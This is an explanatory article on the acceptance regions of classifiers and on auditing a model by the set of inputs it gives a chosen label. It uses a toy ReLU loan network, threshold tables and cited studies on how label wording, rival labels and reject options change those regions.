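# Acceptance regions of classifiers: auditing a model by the inputs it assigns a chosen label

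## What an acceptance region is

The acceptance region of a classifier is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives one chosen label. For a spam filter and the label "not spam", the region contains every possible email that the filter lets through, including emails nobody has written yet. For a phone with a face lock, it contains every image that unlocks the phone. Auditors usually judge a classifier by its answers on a sample of inputs whose correct labels they know. In a region-level audit, they instead choose a label and investigate which inputs receive it, whether or not any sample contains them.

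The two approaches can give different results because a sample is finite and tends to resemble the classifier's training data, while a classifier in use labels any input it receives. A very small example can show this once a few basic terms are defined.

### Classifiers, scores and a small lender

A classifier is a function, fitted to examples, that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives the example of a spam filter, which labels each email "spam" or "non-spam". Most modern classifiers compute a numerical score for each label, then pick the label with the highest score (a step called "argmax"). With only two labels, a classifier can compute a single score and compare it with a threshold, which is equivalent to giving the other label a constant score.

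A neural network computes its scores with many small units arranged in layers. In a ReLU network, the kind that matters most here, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. So ReLU(0.3) is 0.3 and ReLU(−0.3) is 0. Training adjusts the weights and constants. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and that every score is a linear function of the input on each piece. Exact calculations about such networks depend on this fact.

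Now take a lender that knows two things about each applicant, income x1 and debt x2, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its network has two ReLU units:

score = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − 0.25

The network approves the loan when the score is at least 0. The lender wants to approve applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least a quarter of the scale, that is, when x1 ≥ x2 + 0.25. An applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.3 scores 0.6 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.35 and gets the loan. An applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.3 scores −0.15 and is refused. Both decisions match the lender's rule. But an applicant with income 0.1 and debt 0.9 scores 0 + 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the network approves a loan that the lender's rule would refuse.

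The second unit causes the error. When debt is at or below 0.5, that unit outputs zero, and the rest of the formula is exactly the lender's rule. Above 0.5, it adds to the score as debt rises. The weights here are hand-picked, but a trained model could plausibly have the same fault. If no applicant in the training data had debt above 0.5, the second unit would have output zero on every example, so the data could not have corrected it.

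### What a test set measures

An accuracy-based audit compares a classifier's labels with the true labels on a test set, which is a set of labelled examples that developers held back from training. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that get the right label. The other common measures focus on one label, here "approve". Precision is the share of approved applicants who deserved approval. Recall is the share of deserving applicants whom the classifier approves. The false positive rate is the share of undeserving applicants whom it approves.

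Suppose the lender tests the network on 1,000 applicants. The intended rule would approve 400 and refuse 600, but 20 of those 600 have debts high enough to trigger the fault, so the network approves 420. Its accuracy is 98%, its precision is 400/420 (about 95%), its recall is 100%, and its false positive rate is 20/600 (about 3.3%). Recall is 100% on any test set that includes applicants the rule would approve, because the network approves all of them. Which measure matters most depends on the task. Google's guidance for developers recommends recall when a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and advises against accuracy when one label is much more common than the other.

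All four measures are averages over the people in the test set. If every test applicant has debt of at most 0.5, accuracy, precision and recall are all 100% and the false positive rate is zero. Adding a million more such applicants would not change these numbers.

### The definition

Write f for the classifier, D for the input domain (the set of inputs over which the auditor states the audit) and y for the chosen label. The acceptance region is then

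A_y = {x ∈ D : f(x) = y}

or in words, all inputs x in the domain D to which f gives the label y.

The same set has several names. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) call it the acceptance region in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*. They study systems that recognise a person by face, voice, gait or touch, with "accept" as the chosen label and the cube of all feature values between 0 and 1 as the domain. They note that it matches the "decision regions" of decision theory. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) use that name in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* and give an identical definition for image classifiers. Researchers who prove properties of neural networks call it a preimage, the set of inputs that a function maps into a given set of outputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who present a framework for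 provably enclosing preimages in *PREMAP*, give the example of a controller that steers a car, where the preimage of "drive left" is the set of car positions that make the network choose that action.

Since f gives each input exactly one label, the regions of different labels never overlap, and together they fill the domain. Even a picture of pure static must fall in the region of a label such as "dog" or "teapot", unless the designers included a label like "none of these".

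For the lender, let D be the square of incomes and debts between 0 and 1, and let y be "approve". The acceptance region covers 9/16 of the square, about 56%. The lender's own rule approves 9/32, about 28%, all of it inside the acceptance region. (Both areas come from cutting the square along the lines where a unit switches on and adding up the pieces.) So the lender meant to refuse half of the region that the network approves. All of that half has debt above 0.5, and from debt 0.75 upwards the network approves everyone, even applicants with no income. These figures are shares of possible applicants, with every point of the square counted equally. The number of actual customers who will get a bad loan depends on who applies.

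### Why the domain has to be stated

A network's acceptance region depends on the domain as well as the weights. If we restrict the lender's domain to applicants with debt of at most 0.5, the region fills half of the new domain and contains only applicants the lender wants. The fault disappears even though the network has not changed. An auditor's report that a region contains no bad inputs therefore means little unless it also states the domain.

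An unlimited domain causes problems. Hein and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, under a mild condition, moving far enough from the origin in almost any direction brings the network's confidence in some label arbitrarily close to 100%. Confidence here means the scores after the usual conversion into percentages that add up to 100. In the loan network, for example, an applicant with income 0 and debt 10, ten times the top of the scale, gets a score of 9.25. Against a constant score of 0 for "refuse", that converts into more than 99.9% confidence in approval. The theorem holds only on an unbounded domain, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It also makes no sense to ask what share of an infinite plane the region fills.

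The right limits on the domain depend on the question. Swaminathan and Akgün take all arrays of real numbers as their domain, including arrays that no image file could store. This suits their study of the shape of regions, which requires moving freely through the space. Someone who wants to know what a user could upload should restrict the domain to valid pixel values. Zhang and colleagues include the restriction in their definition of a "restricted preimage", which specifies an input region as well as a set of outputs.

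An acceptance region can also be defined over features instead of raw inputs, because many systems first convert an input into a list of features and then classify the features. Zhao and colleagues describe face recognition in which an image of 60 by 60 pixels becomes a list of 512 numbers, and they treat an interface that receives images separately from one that receives the 512 numbers. The acceptance region over feature lists can contain lists that no photograph produces. Whether those lists are a problem depends on whether an outsider can submit features directly, which can't be determined by studying the network because it depends on how the system is deployed.

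### Ties

When two labels share the highest score, the definition needs a further rule, and papers differ on what it should be. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) leaves the label undefined, so a tied input belongs to no region. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a network that assigns a car to one of four parking lots. They include an input in lot 1's region if its score for lot 1 is at least as high as its score for every other lot, so an input tied between lots 1 and 2 belongs to both regions.

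When labels tie for the highest score, software still has to return one, and its choice can depend on the version and the processor. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, applies the highest-score rule with *torch.argmax*, which returns the first of the tied labels. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6.0 reported that it returned the last one, and someone replied that they recalled a fix from version 1.7 on. According to the documentation of MindSpore, another library, the label returned on Ascend processors need not be the first tied one. The same weights can therefore have slightly different acceptance regions on different machines.

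The tie rule usually hardly matters. In the loan example, the ties are the points where the score is exactly 0, such as income 0.5 with debt 0.25, and they form a line with no area. But an exception is easy to construct. Where income is below debt and debt is below 0.5, both of the lender's units output zero, so the score is −0.25 throughout. Changing the last constant in the formula from −0.25 to 0 makes that whole triangle, an eighth of the square, score exactly 0. The network then approves every possible applicant if the rule is "at least 0", but refuses only those in the triangle if the rule is "above 0". A flat piece like this violates the mild condition in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which requires that no two labels' scores vary in the same way across a piece. They find a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. That may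 be right for large image classifiers, but for networks with only a few units it seems wiser to write the tie rule down.

### Neighbouring notions

The intended region is the set of inputs that the people who specify the task decide should get the chosen label. The acceptance region depends on what the network actually does, so the two can differ. The network may accept inputs it should refuse, or refuse inputs it should accept. The lender's network makes only the first kind of error.

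The lender also has a rule that covers every point of the domain, which most tasks lack. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, the "ground truth" is a second classifier that gives the correct label only for the points of a finite data set. Nobody can write down a rule for "dog" that covers all possible pixel arrays. A region-level audit of an image classifier therefore has to use a partial description of the intended region, for instance that static is not a dog, and it can find only the faults which that description covers.

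The decision boundary is the line or surface where the label changes. For the lender, it runs diagonally from income 0.25 and debt 0 up to income 0.75 and debt 0.5, then straight up to debt 0.75, then left to the edge of the square. Someone who has this line and the label of one point on each side can rebuild the acceptance region. In practice, research on boundaries concerns the part near a particular input. Swaminathan and Akgün distinguish the local question of how near the boundary is to a natural image from the global question of the region's overall shape. A small change may push an image out of its region even if the region is large and in one piece.

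Their own experiment examined the global form. They took four images with the same label, joined them into a loop that stayed inside the region, and tried to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the region. They tried 1,000 loops on each of six well-known image classifiers, and all 6,000 attempts succeeded. This suggests that the regions have no holes, at least at the resolution tested and along the loops sampled. A simple shape is little reassurance about a model, however. The lender's acceptance region is also in one piece, yet it contains both the sound applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.3 and the hopeless one with income 0.1 and debt 0.9. Raising the debt first and then lowering the income leads from one to the other without a refusal.

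A robustness check tries to prove that every input within a small, chosen distance of a given input gets the same label. Zhang and colleagues contrast this yes-or-no question about a given neighbourhood with their own task of finding a preimage, which requires describing a set. If the sound applicant's income and debt each vary by 0.1, the network approves throughout, so the check succeeds. The check also succeeds for the hopeless applicant, because the network approves throughout the same variation. Robustness is worth having, but a successful check shows only that the label is stable, and the label may still be wrong.

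### The same phrase in statistics, and in FARE

Statisticians used the term "acceptance region" long before it appeared in machine learning. A hypothesis test starts from a default claim, the null hypothesis, and computes a summary of the data, the test statistic. The University of Bath's *Chapter 4 Hypothesis testing* defines the critical region as the values of the statistic that lead to rejection of the null hypothesis, and the acceptance region as all the others. For example, a statistician who suspects that a coin favours heads might toss it ten times and reject the null hypothesis that it is fair if it lands heads nine or more times, which a fair coin does with probability 0.011. The acceptance region is then the set of head counts from 0 to 8.

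The acceptance regions of a statistical test and a classifier both contain the cases that lead to "accept". A statistician chooses the test's region so that the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim stays below a fixed figure, often 5%. A classifier's region results from training, without anyone choosing it, and the auditor examines it as it is. Each point in the test's region summarises a whole dataset, while each point in the classifier's region is a single input.

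*Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection* (2022) draws on both traditions. It builds a classifier from hypothesis tests, one per class, of whether a new observation could belong to that class. The acceptance region of a class is the set of observations that its test does not reject. These regions can overlap and leave gaps, so the classifier may return several labels or none. By contrast, each input in the domain belongs to exactly one region A_y.

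A recent use of the phrase is easier to confuse with the subject at hand, because it also comes from auditing. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, short for Forensic Acceptance Region Estimation, consider a company that gets an image generator certified and later quietly swaps it for a cheaper one. Customers and auditors see only the images. While the certified generator is still available, the auditor collects 100,000 of its images and trains a verifier on them and on nothing else. The verifier cuts an image into square patches, scores each patch for traces foreign to the certified generator, and averages the most suspicious patch scores into one number s(x). It accepts the image when s(x) is at most a threshold τ. The auditor sets τ on 10,000 further certified images so that about 1% of genuine ones fail. (Yao and Juarez count "not certified" as the positive label, so their false positive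 is a genuine image that the verifier rejects, whereas the lender's false positive is a bad loan approved.)

The set of images with s(x) ≤ τ is an acceptance region as defined above, with the verifier as the classifier. In FARE the auditor builds this region and uses it to check the generator, whereas in a region-level audit the region belongs to the model being audited, and the auditor wants to learn what it contains. One could also run a region-level audit on FARE's verifier to find which images from other generators it would accept. Yao and Juarez do a little of this when they attack their verifier with images altered so that it accepts them.

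### What an auditor can reach

How much an auditor can learn about a region depends on their access to the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs. White-box access means seeing everything inside the model, including the weights, and being able to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the values of some inner units. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every part of it.

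The terms are not quite settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and deployment records but not to the model's internals, so an auditor with grey-box access in this sense may not see any activations. It gives the external regulator as the typical black-box investigator and the model's owner as the typical white-box one.

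A query to a black box shows whether an input is in A_y. Some systems deliberately disclose nothing more. Zhao and colleagues note that a biometric system should return only "accept" or "reject", since a graded confidence would let an attacker adjust an input step by step until it passes. An auditor can send many random inputs to estimate how much of the domain the region fills, and look at the accepted ones to get an impression of what it contains. This works immediately in the lender example, because more than a quarter of all random applicants are wrongly approved. It works much less well when the wrongly accepted inputs fill a tiny fraction of a space with thousands of dimensions. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to understand a system completely from queries alone, and that query-based methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets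 miss.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate the acceptance region. For two ReLU units, reading the formula is enough to see that the term ReLU(x2 − 0.5) raises the score as debt grows, which no sensible lender wants. Larger networks require algorithms that compute the region exactly or find a region proven to contain it. The auditor needs the weights for this, or at least a way to run the algorithms on them. Casper and colleagues call the second arrangement "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors may run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ties the level of confidence an audit can provide to the auditor's access. The lowest of its four proposed assurance levels relies on a few weeks of queries through the developer's interface plus some internal information. White-box access begins at the third level, with an engagement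 of several years.

Casper and colleagues add a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results, but not the model itself. An auditor cannot determine what is in an acceptance region from these materials, but can use them to decide where to look. For example, if the lender's files stated that no applicant in the training data had debt above 0.5, an auditor would look first at the upper half of the square.

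## How the choice of label shapes the region

Before examining an acceptance region, an auditor has to decide what counts as acceptance, which can be a single label, a group of labels, a minimum score, or the answer "none of these". Each choice gives the same network a different region, and a bad choice can hide the network's faults.

### Writing the choice as inequalities

Take a network that scores a picture for "car", "truck", "dog" and "cat" and returns the label with the highest score. A picture lies in the region of "car" when

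y_car ≥ y_truck, y_car ≥ y_dog and y_car ≥ y_cat

where y_car is the score for "car", and so on. Each rival label contributes one linear inequality. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to sets of outputs that a list of linear inequalities can describe, so a single label always qualifies. The region in the space of pictures is usually much more complicated, because the network that turns pixels into scores is not linear.

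Sometimes it doesn't matter which of several labels an input gets. If a car park barrier opens for any vehicle, confusing cars with trucks does no harm, so the auditor would examine the union of the two regions, which contains every picture labelled "car" or "truck". A single list of linear inequalities cannot describe this union, because a set described that way always contains the midpoint of any two of its points. For example, a picture with scores of 4 for "car", 0 for "truck" and 3 for "dog" (with "cat" far behind) is in the union, and so is one with scores of 0, 4 and 3. Halfway between them, the scores are 2, 2 and 3, and the top label is "dog". The auditor therefore has to work out the "car" and "truck" regions separately and join the results, which is easy because the two regions overlap only in ties.

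The barrier might instead open when the confidences for "car" and "truck" add up to more than 50%. It would then open for a picture with 30% for "car", 30% for "truck" and 40% for "dog", although the union of labels excludes that picture. The auditor should use the same condition as the barrier's software.

The condition can also be a minimum confidence. With two labels, a confidence of at least 90% means that the winning label's score leads the other's by at least ln 9, about 2.2, which is again a linear inequality. With more labels, the confidence depends on all the scores at once, and no finite list of linear inequalities describes this condition exactly, but linear inequalities can still bracket it. With ten labels, for example, 90% confidence requires a lead of at least ln 9 over every other label, and a lead of at least ln 81, about 4.4, over every other label guarantees it.

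### Raising the threshold

If an applicant's score is at least 0.1, it is also at least 0. Raising a threshold therefore always produces a region inside the previous one. For the lender's network, the regions shrink as follows, with every point of the square counted equally:

| Approve when the score is at least | Share of possible applicants approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Share of deserving applicants approved |
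|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0% | – | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.25 the fault disappears, because in this example no applicant with debt above 0.5 happens to score higher than that. But the lender also turns away more than half of the deserving applicants. The network's highest possible score is 0.75, so the region in the last row, "approve with a score above 0.9", is empty. An auditor who examined it would find no faults, whatever faults the network has.

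Software often acts on a label only above some confidence threshold and sends the remaining cases to a person. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) reports results at two thresholds for Ru-Jev, a Russian-language model that chooses among options supplied by the caller. At a threshold of 0.54, it answers 90% of 13,373 validation questions and gets 85.9% of those right. At 0.85, it answers half of the questions and gets 96.7% of those right. Beskorovainyi calls these figures optimistic because the same data helped to select the released version. The region above the threshold is the natural one to audit, because nobody reviews the answers there.

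The threshold in the table decides who gets a loan. An audit also needs a threshold for what counts as good enough, and the two are easy to confuse. *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) calls the first the classification threshold and the second the claim threshold. Suppose the lender claims that at least 95% of the approved area satisfies its rule. At a classification threshold of 0, only 50% does, so the claim is false. The lender could make it true by raising the classification threshold to 0.25, which changes who gets a loan. Lowering the claim threshold from 95% to 50% would also make the claim true, but the lender would still approve the same bad loans.

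Zhang and colleagues separate the classification threshold from the claim threshold in their notation. They define a property as a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs, and a minimum share of the inputs whose outputs must meet the condition. The classification threshold belongs in the condition on the outputs, and the minimum share is the claim threshold. In one of their examples, a parking network must choose lot 1 for at least 90% of the positions inside lot 1, so the claim threshold is 90%.

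Fernández-Barrios and colleagues insist that an analyst fix both before seeing results, because either could otherwise be adjusted until the audit passes. The same goes for the performance measure. In 19,680 paired comparisons of simulated audits, they replaced plain accuracy and its reference value with weighted accuracy and its own reference value. This changed 536 verdicts from "supported" to "unresolved" and 226 from "unresolved" to "supported".

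### Approve or refuse

The lender's network refuses 7/16 of the square, about 44%, and the lender's rule would refuse all of these applicants too. An auditor who chose the label "refuse" could therefore examine a million refused applicants, or prove a theorem about the whole region, and find nothing wrong. An auditor who chose "approve" for the same network and domain would find that half of the approved region should have been refused.

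An audit of a label's region can reveal inputs that should not have received the label, but not inputs that should have received it and didn't, because those are in other labels' regions. If the classifier has only two labels, the missed inputs are all in the other label's region, but if it has a thousand, the dog pictures it fails to label "dog" may be scattered over 999 regions.

It therefore makes sense to start with the label that does the most harm when wrongly assigned. If the lender earns 500 on a good loan of 10,000 and loses the whole sum on a bad one, a wrongful approval costs as much as 20 wrongful refusals, so the audit would start with "approve". For a face lock, it would start with "unlock". For a medical screening programme, it would probably start with "healthy", because someone wrongly given that label goes home without the second test that an "ill" label usually leads to.

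The seriousness of an error depends, however, on whom it affects. A deserving applicant cares about wrongful refusals, and an audit of "approve" would miss any that the lender's network made. When wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals are both serious, the auditor has to examine both regions, which make up the entire domain if there are only two labels.

### Labels that the user types

The lender's labels are fixed, but in other classifiers the user types in the labels, and the words become part of the classifier. CLIP, an image–text model from 2021, converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that it can compare. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes how to turn such a model into a classifier. A template turns the user's label "dog" into "a photo of a dog", and the classifier returns the label whose phrase is most similar to the picture.

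A prompted language model instead gets both the text and the list of labels in its prompt. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) gives a formula for the case where each label is a single token, the unit in which such models write. If z_k is the model's score for writing label k next, the probability of that label is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the listed labels. The winning label is the one with the highest score, so it again satisfies one linear inequality per rival, here z_k > z_j. But the scores depend on the whole prompt, including the order of the labels, so reordering the list can change the regions.

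The wording of the labels can matter a great deal. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* reports that CLIP correctly classified 89.0% of the pictures in the ten-category CIFAR-10 collection with English labels and 9.1%, no better than guessing, with Swahili ones. CLIP presumably learned little Swahili, so synonyms are a fairer test. *SynCLIP* (2026) replaced category names with synonyms in two existing systems for finding objects in pictures. On categories absent from training, their scores on a standard measure of precision fell from 37.6 to 28.8 and from 41.0 to 31.5. Training designed to make synonyms interchangeable reduced the loss to 4.4 points.

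Beskorovainyi tested the effect of wording by giving Ru-Jev the same 1,000 requests and changing only the names of the 18 possible categories, such as "weather" and "alarm". Each request came with five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The newer of two releases chose correctly 96% of the time when the labels were ordinary Russian words, which had also appeared in its training data. Its accuracy was 86% with jargon borrowed from English, 78% with office slang, and 27% with opaque letter codes.

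Bad wording can leave a label with an almost empty region. When the label for general questions was worded as jargon, the older release, choosing among all 18 labels, gave it to only 7 requests, although 106 belonged there. An auditor who looked only at those 7 requests could easily miss the problem.

Longer labels can attract inputs merely by being longer. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, showed image–text models a picture with four descriptions and asked which one fitted. GPT-4o matched 71% of bird pictures when all four descriptions were long. When only the correct one was short, it managed 45%, and when only the correct one was long, 93%. (None of the descriptions named the species.)

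Neither short nor long labels are always better. Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, found that adding detail to the labels "sitting", "standing" and "walking/running" lowered one image–text model's accuracy from 68.8% to 55.1%, though on only 285 pictures. A weaker model improved on the ambiguous categories. The wording of the question around the label also matters. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) asked a language model about Reuters news articles, one topic at a time. Changing the question from whether the article "expresses" a topic to whether the topic is its main one raised the score from 60.6 to 80.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The same change slightly lowered the score on a collection of EU laws. An auditor of such a classifier has to record the labels, their order and the surrounding prompt, because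 changing any of them can change the region.

### Rival labels

A label's region also depends on the other labels in the list. Suppose phrases and pictures are points on an arc from 0° to 90°, and a picture gets the label nearest to it. With "dog" at 0° and "car" at 90°, the region of "dog" runs from 0° to 45°. If the user adds "wolf" at 40°, the border between "dog" and "wolf" lies at 20°, so the region of "dog" shrinks to 0° to 20°. A picture at 30° changes from "dog" to "wolf" even though it is as similar to "dog" as before.

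In a classifier that scores each label separately, as CLIP does, a new label can only shrink the existing regions, since an input must then satisfy one more inequality to stay in any of them. This may correct errors. If the picture at 30° shows a wolf, the short list forced an error that the longer list corrects. An auditor who tests "dog" against "car" alone would find wolves in the region of "dog" that might not be there with the full list. By contrast, a condition on the similarity itself doesn't depend on the other labels. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle, so "similarity to 'dog' of at least 0.9" always covers 0° to about 26°.

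Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how the list of available labels affects a model's choices on 625 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. GPT-4o chose ImageNet's own label for 99.6% of the pictures when the alternatives were three random categories, 90.7% when they were three categories that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when the list included all 1,000 categories. A test with a few random alternatives is therefore a poor guide to the region a label will have in a longer list.

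When a model reads the whole list of labels before scoring, a new label can also change the odds between the old ones. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on Jev, a commercial service that returns a probability for each option. For each of 2,500 customer requests and news items, they offered the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third option. If the third option were irrelevant, the odds between the original two would stay the same.

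The odds moved every time, even when the addition was an unrelated news topic that got at most 0.1% of the probability. For the close cases in the two collections of requests, the odds typically changed by a factor of about 1.2, slightly more than they varied between identical calls. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Across all the banking requests, the top choice changed in 5–6% of cases after an ordinary addition and in 15% after a paraphrase. Some of these changes may be noise, because two identical calls to Jev usually return slightly different probabilities. For a service like this, the acceptance region needs a further convention, such as counting an input as accepted if it gets the label in most of ten calls.

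Rajput and colleagues also ran a model that scores each option separately, and its odds barely moved. A language model that read the full list was far less stable than Jev, and its odds typically shifted by a factor of two to three. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option also made it stable, but its accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. Comparing options with each other evidently helps the model choose, but it also means that the region for "dog" is defined only relative to a particular list.

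### "None of these"

The simplest way to let a classifier decline an input is to give "none of these" a constant score t. An input then gets the label "dog" only if y_dog is higher than the scores of the other labels and is at least t. The region of "none of these" contains the inputs for which every other label scores at most t, so a single list of linear inequalities again defines the region.

Many systems apply the threshold to confidence instead, rejecting an input if the confidence of its top label is too low. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that this can fail because confidence is divided among the listed labels, so it measures how much better the top label fits than the others. An unfamiliar bird that looks a little like a nighthawk and nothing like any other listed species can get almost 100% confidence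 for "nighthawk".

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 bird species and tested it on 100 others. A confidence threshold accepted only 16% of all pictures of unknown species, but 44% of those to which the classifier had given at least 90% confidence. For unknown aircraft types, it accepted 87% of such high-confidence pictures. That figure was 48% with an older image model, although the newer, stronger model was much better on the known types. So raising the threshold, which fixed the lender's network, may do little here. Their own method also checks whether a picture resembles the training examples of the label it is about to get. This reduced the 44% for birds to 20% and the 87% for aircraft to 7%, but it also rejected 41% of the known birds and 70% of the known aircraft.

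With typed labels, the user can add "none of the above" to the list. On the arc, this phrase would have a position like any other label, and the pictures near it would be assigned to it. These need not be the pictures that fit no other label. Models that read the list can do better, but not reliably. Atabuzzaman and colleagues removed the correct description of each bird and left descriptions that were close but wrong, so "none of the above" was the only right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 3.2% of the time and InternVL 2.5-8B chose it 17.7% of the time. Both chose it almost always in a test with dog pictures, where the wrong options came from unrelated subjects.

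Larger language models also have trouble rejecting every option. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and told nine models to abstain if no option was valid, with a penalty for wrong answers. The models still picked a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7%. Inability to solve the questions explains only part of this, since GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference. The explicit instruction to abstain helped a good deal. With it, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 9% of the questions it could otherwise solve, compared with 31% without it.

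Models sometimes decline to choose a listed label even when told to. Kisel and colleagues instructed image–text models to answer only from the list of 1,000 ImageNet categories, but GPT-4o gave some other answer for 5.3% of the pictures and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Among pictures that fitted no listed category, these rates rose to 16.4% and 42.5%, so some of the off-list answers were sensible. In one case GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not on the list, while human annotators working from the list had settled on "albatross" and "mountain". Kisel and colleagues replace each off-list answer with the most similar listed label. This raises accuracy, but it also puts the picture GPT-4o called a seagull back into the region of a listed label.

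To check whether a reject option works, an auditor should look mainly at the regions of the ordinary labels, because the inputs the option failed to reject end up there.

### A label's name and its use

Bad approvals cost the lender money because its software pays out whenever the network returns "approve". If someone renamed that label "label 1", the region and the payments would stay the same. When the region of "dog" contains wolves, perhaps the model just uses the word more broadly than the user does, but a similar explanation for bad approvals would not reduce the lender's losses.

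The name matters more when users type the labels, because the region then depends on it. Users can also add a definition, but the model may not follow it. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists of categories for political texts, each with a written definition, and then shuffled the definitions so that every one stood next to the wrong name. They tried ten rearrangements on 1,000 news reports about protests. The answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched the name's original meaning in 55.8% of cases and the supplied definition in 10.75%. For sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 30.3% and 3.2%. In a smaller test with 200 protest reports, the larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the name 57% of the time and the definition 24.5%. Training two small models on human-labelled examples made them follow the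 original meanings more closely, but did not reliably make them follow the definitions.

A definition that contradicts its label is a strange instruction, and a human assistant might also take it for a mistake. Less drastic edits can work. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that rewriting the definition of the category "descriptive" raised its precision and left its recall unchanged. The model wrongly applied the label to fewer documents and still found the same share of the documents that belonged in the category.

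The name may also suggest a different criterion from the one the model uses. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) found that CLIP tends to mistake a yellow eggplant for something usually yellow, such as a lemon, and that its accuracy on pictures of fruit and vegetables dropped from 81% to 51% when their colours were unusual. An auditor who finds eggplants in the region of "lemon" has a good chance of working out that the model relies on colour, which a user would not guess from the label alone.

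The region is therefore good evidence of how a model uses a label, but it contains no information about what the user meant. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes a hypothetical student who sends news articles to a language model with the instruction "Classify as protest: yes/no", which gives the model no definition beyond the word itself. If the model leaves out strikes, the results are wrong for a student whose theory counts strikes as protests. The same instruction and the same region would be correct for another student whose theory excludes them. An auditor can't tell from the articles in the region which student is using the model, and has to ask.

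## How large the region is, and why error rates do not show it

Once an auditor has chosen a label and a domain, the simplest thing to measure is the region's size. There are two ways to measure it, and they can give very different results for the same region.

### Volume and probability mass

The volume of a region is the share of the domain that it fills when all inputs count equally. The lender's acceptance region has a volume of 9/16. Its probability mass is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution P falls in it:

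P(A_y) = Pr[f(x) = y], with x drawn from P

If P is the distribution of applicants, the mass of the acceptance region is the share of applicants who get a loan. The region's volume is its mass under the uniform distribution, which gives equally sized parts of the domain equal probability.

A region's volume and its mass under P generally do not constrain each other. The part of the square that the lender wrongly approves has a volume of 9/32, about 28%. Its mass is zero if nobody with a debt above 0.5 applies, and 100% if only people with debts above 0.75 apply. Volume limits mass only if P is not too concentrated in any part of the domain. If P makes no part more than k times as likely as the uniform distribution does, a region's mass is at most k times its volume. This bound can be useful with two features, but k grows very quickly with more. A distribution that spreads each of 512 features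 evenly over half of its range already has k = 2^512, or about 10^154.

The false positive rate is also a probability mass, the chance that an undeserving applicant drawn from the same source as the test set lands in the acceptance region. The same network can therefore have different rates on different test sets. If the test applicants all have debts of at most 0.5, the lender's rate is 0. If they come uniformly from the whole square, 23/32 of them are undeserving and 9/32 are both undeserving and approved, so the rate is 9/23, or about 39%.

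### Random inputs and biometric logins

Zhao and colleagues investigated how often a biometric login accepts a random input. This chance can be large even when the false positive rate is zero. In a toy example, a login uses a single feature between 0 and 1. The owner's samples all lie below 0.5, everyone else's lie above it, and the classifier accepts anything below 0.5. It makes no errors on either group but accepts half of all random inputs. This is a counterexample to earlier researchers' arguments that the chance is exponentially small or that it can be read from the false positive rate.

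They also prove two propositions. The first is that a classifier can make no errors on a dataset and still have an acceptance region of positive volume. Their proof uses the perceptron, an algorithm that finds a flat boundary between two groups of points if one exists. At least one of the owner's samples lies strictly on the "accept" side of this boundary, so the accept side must have positive volume within the cube of possible feature values.

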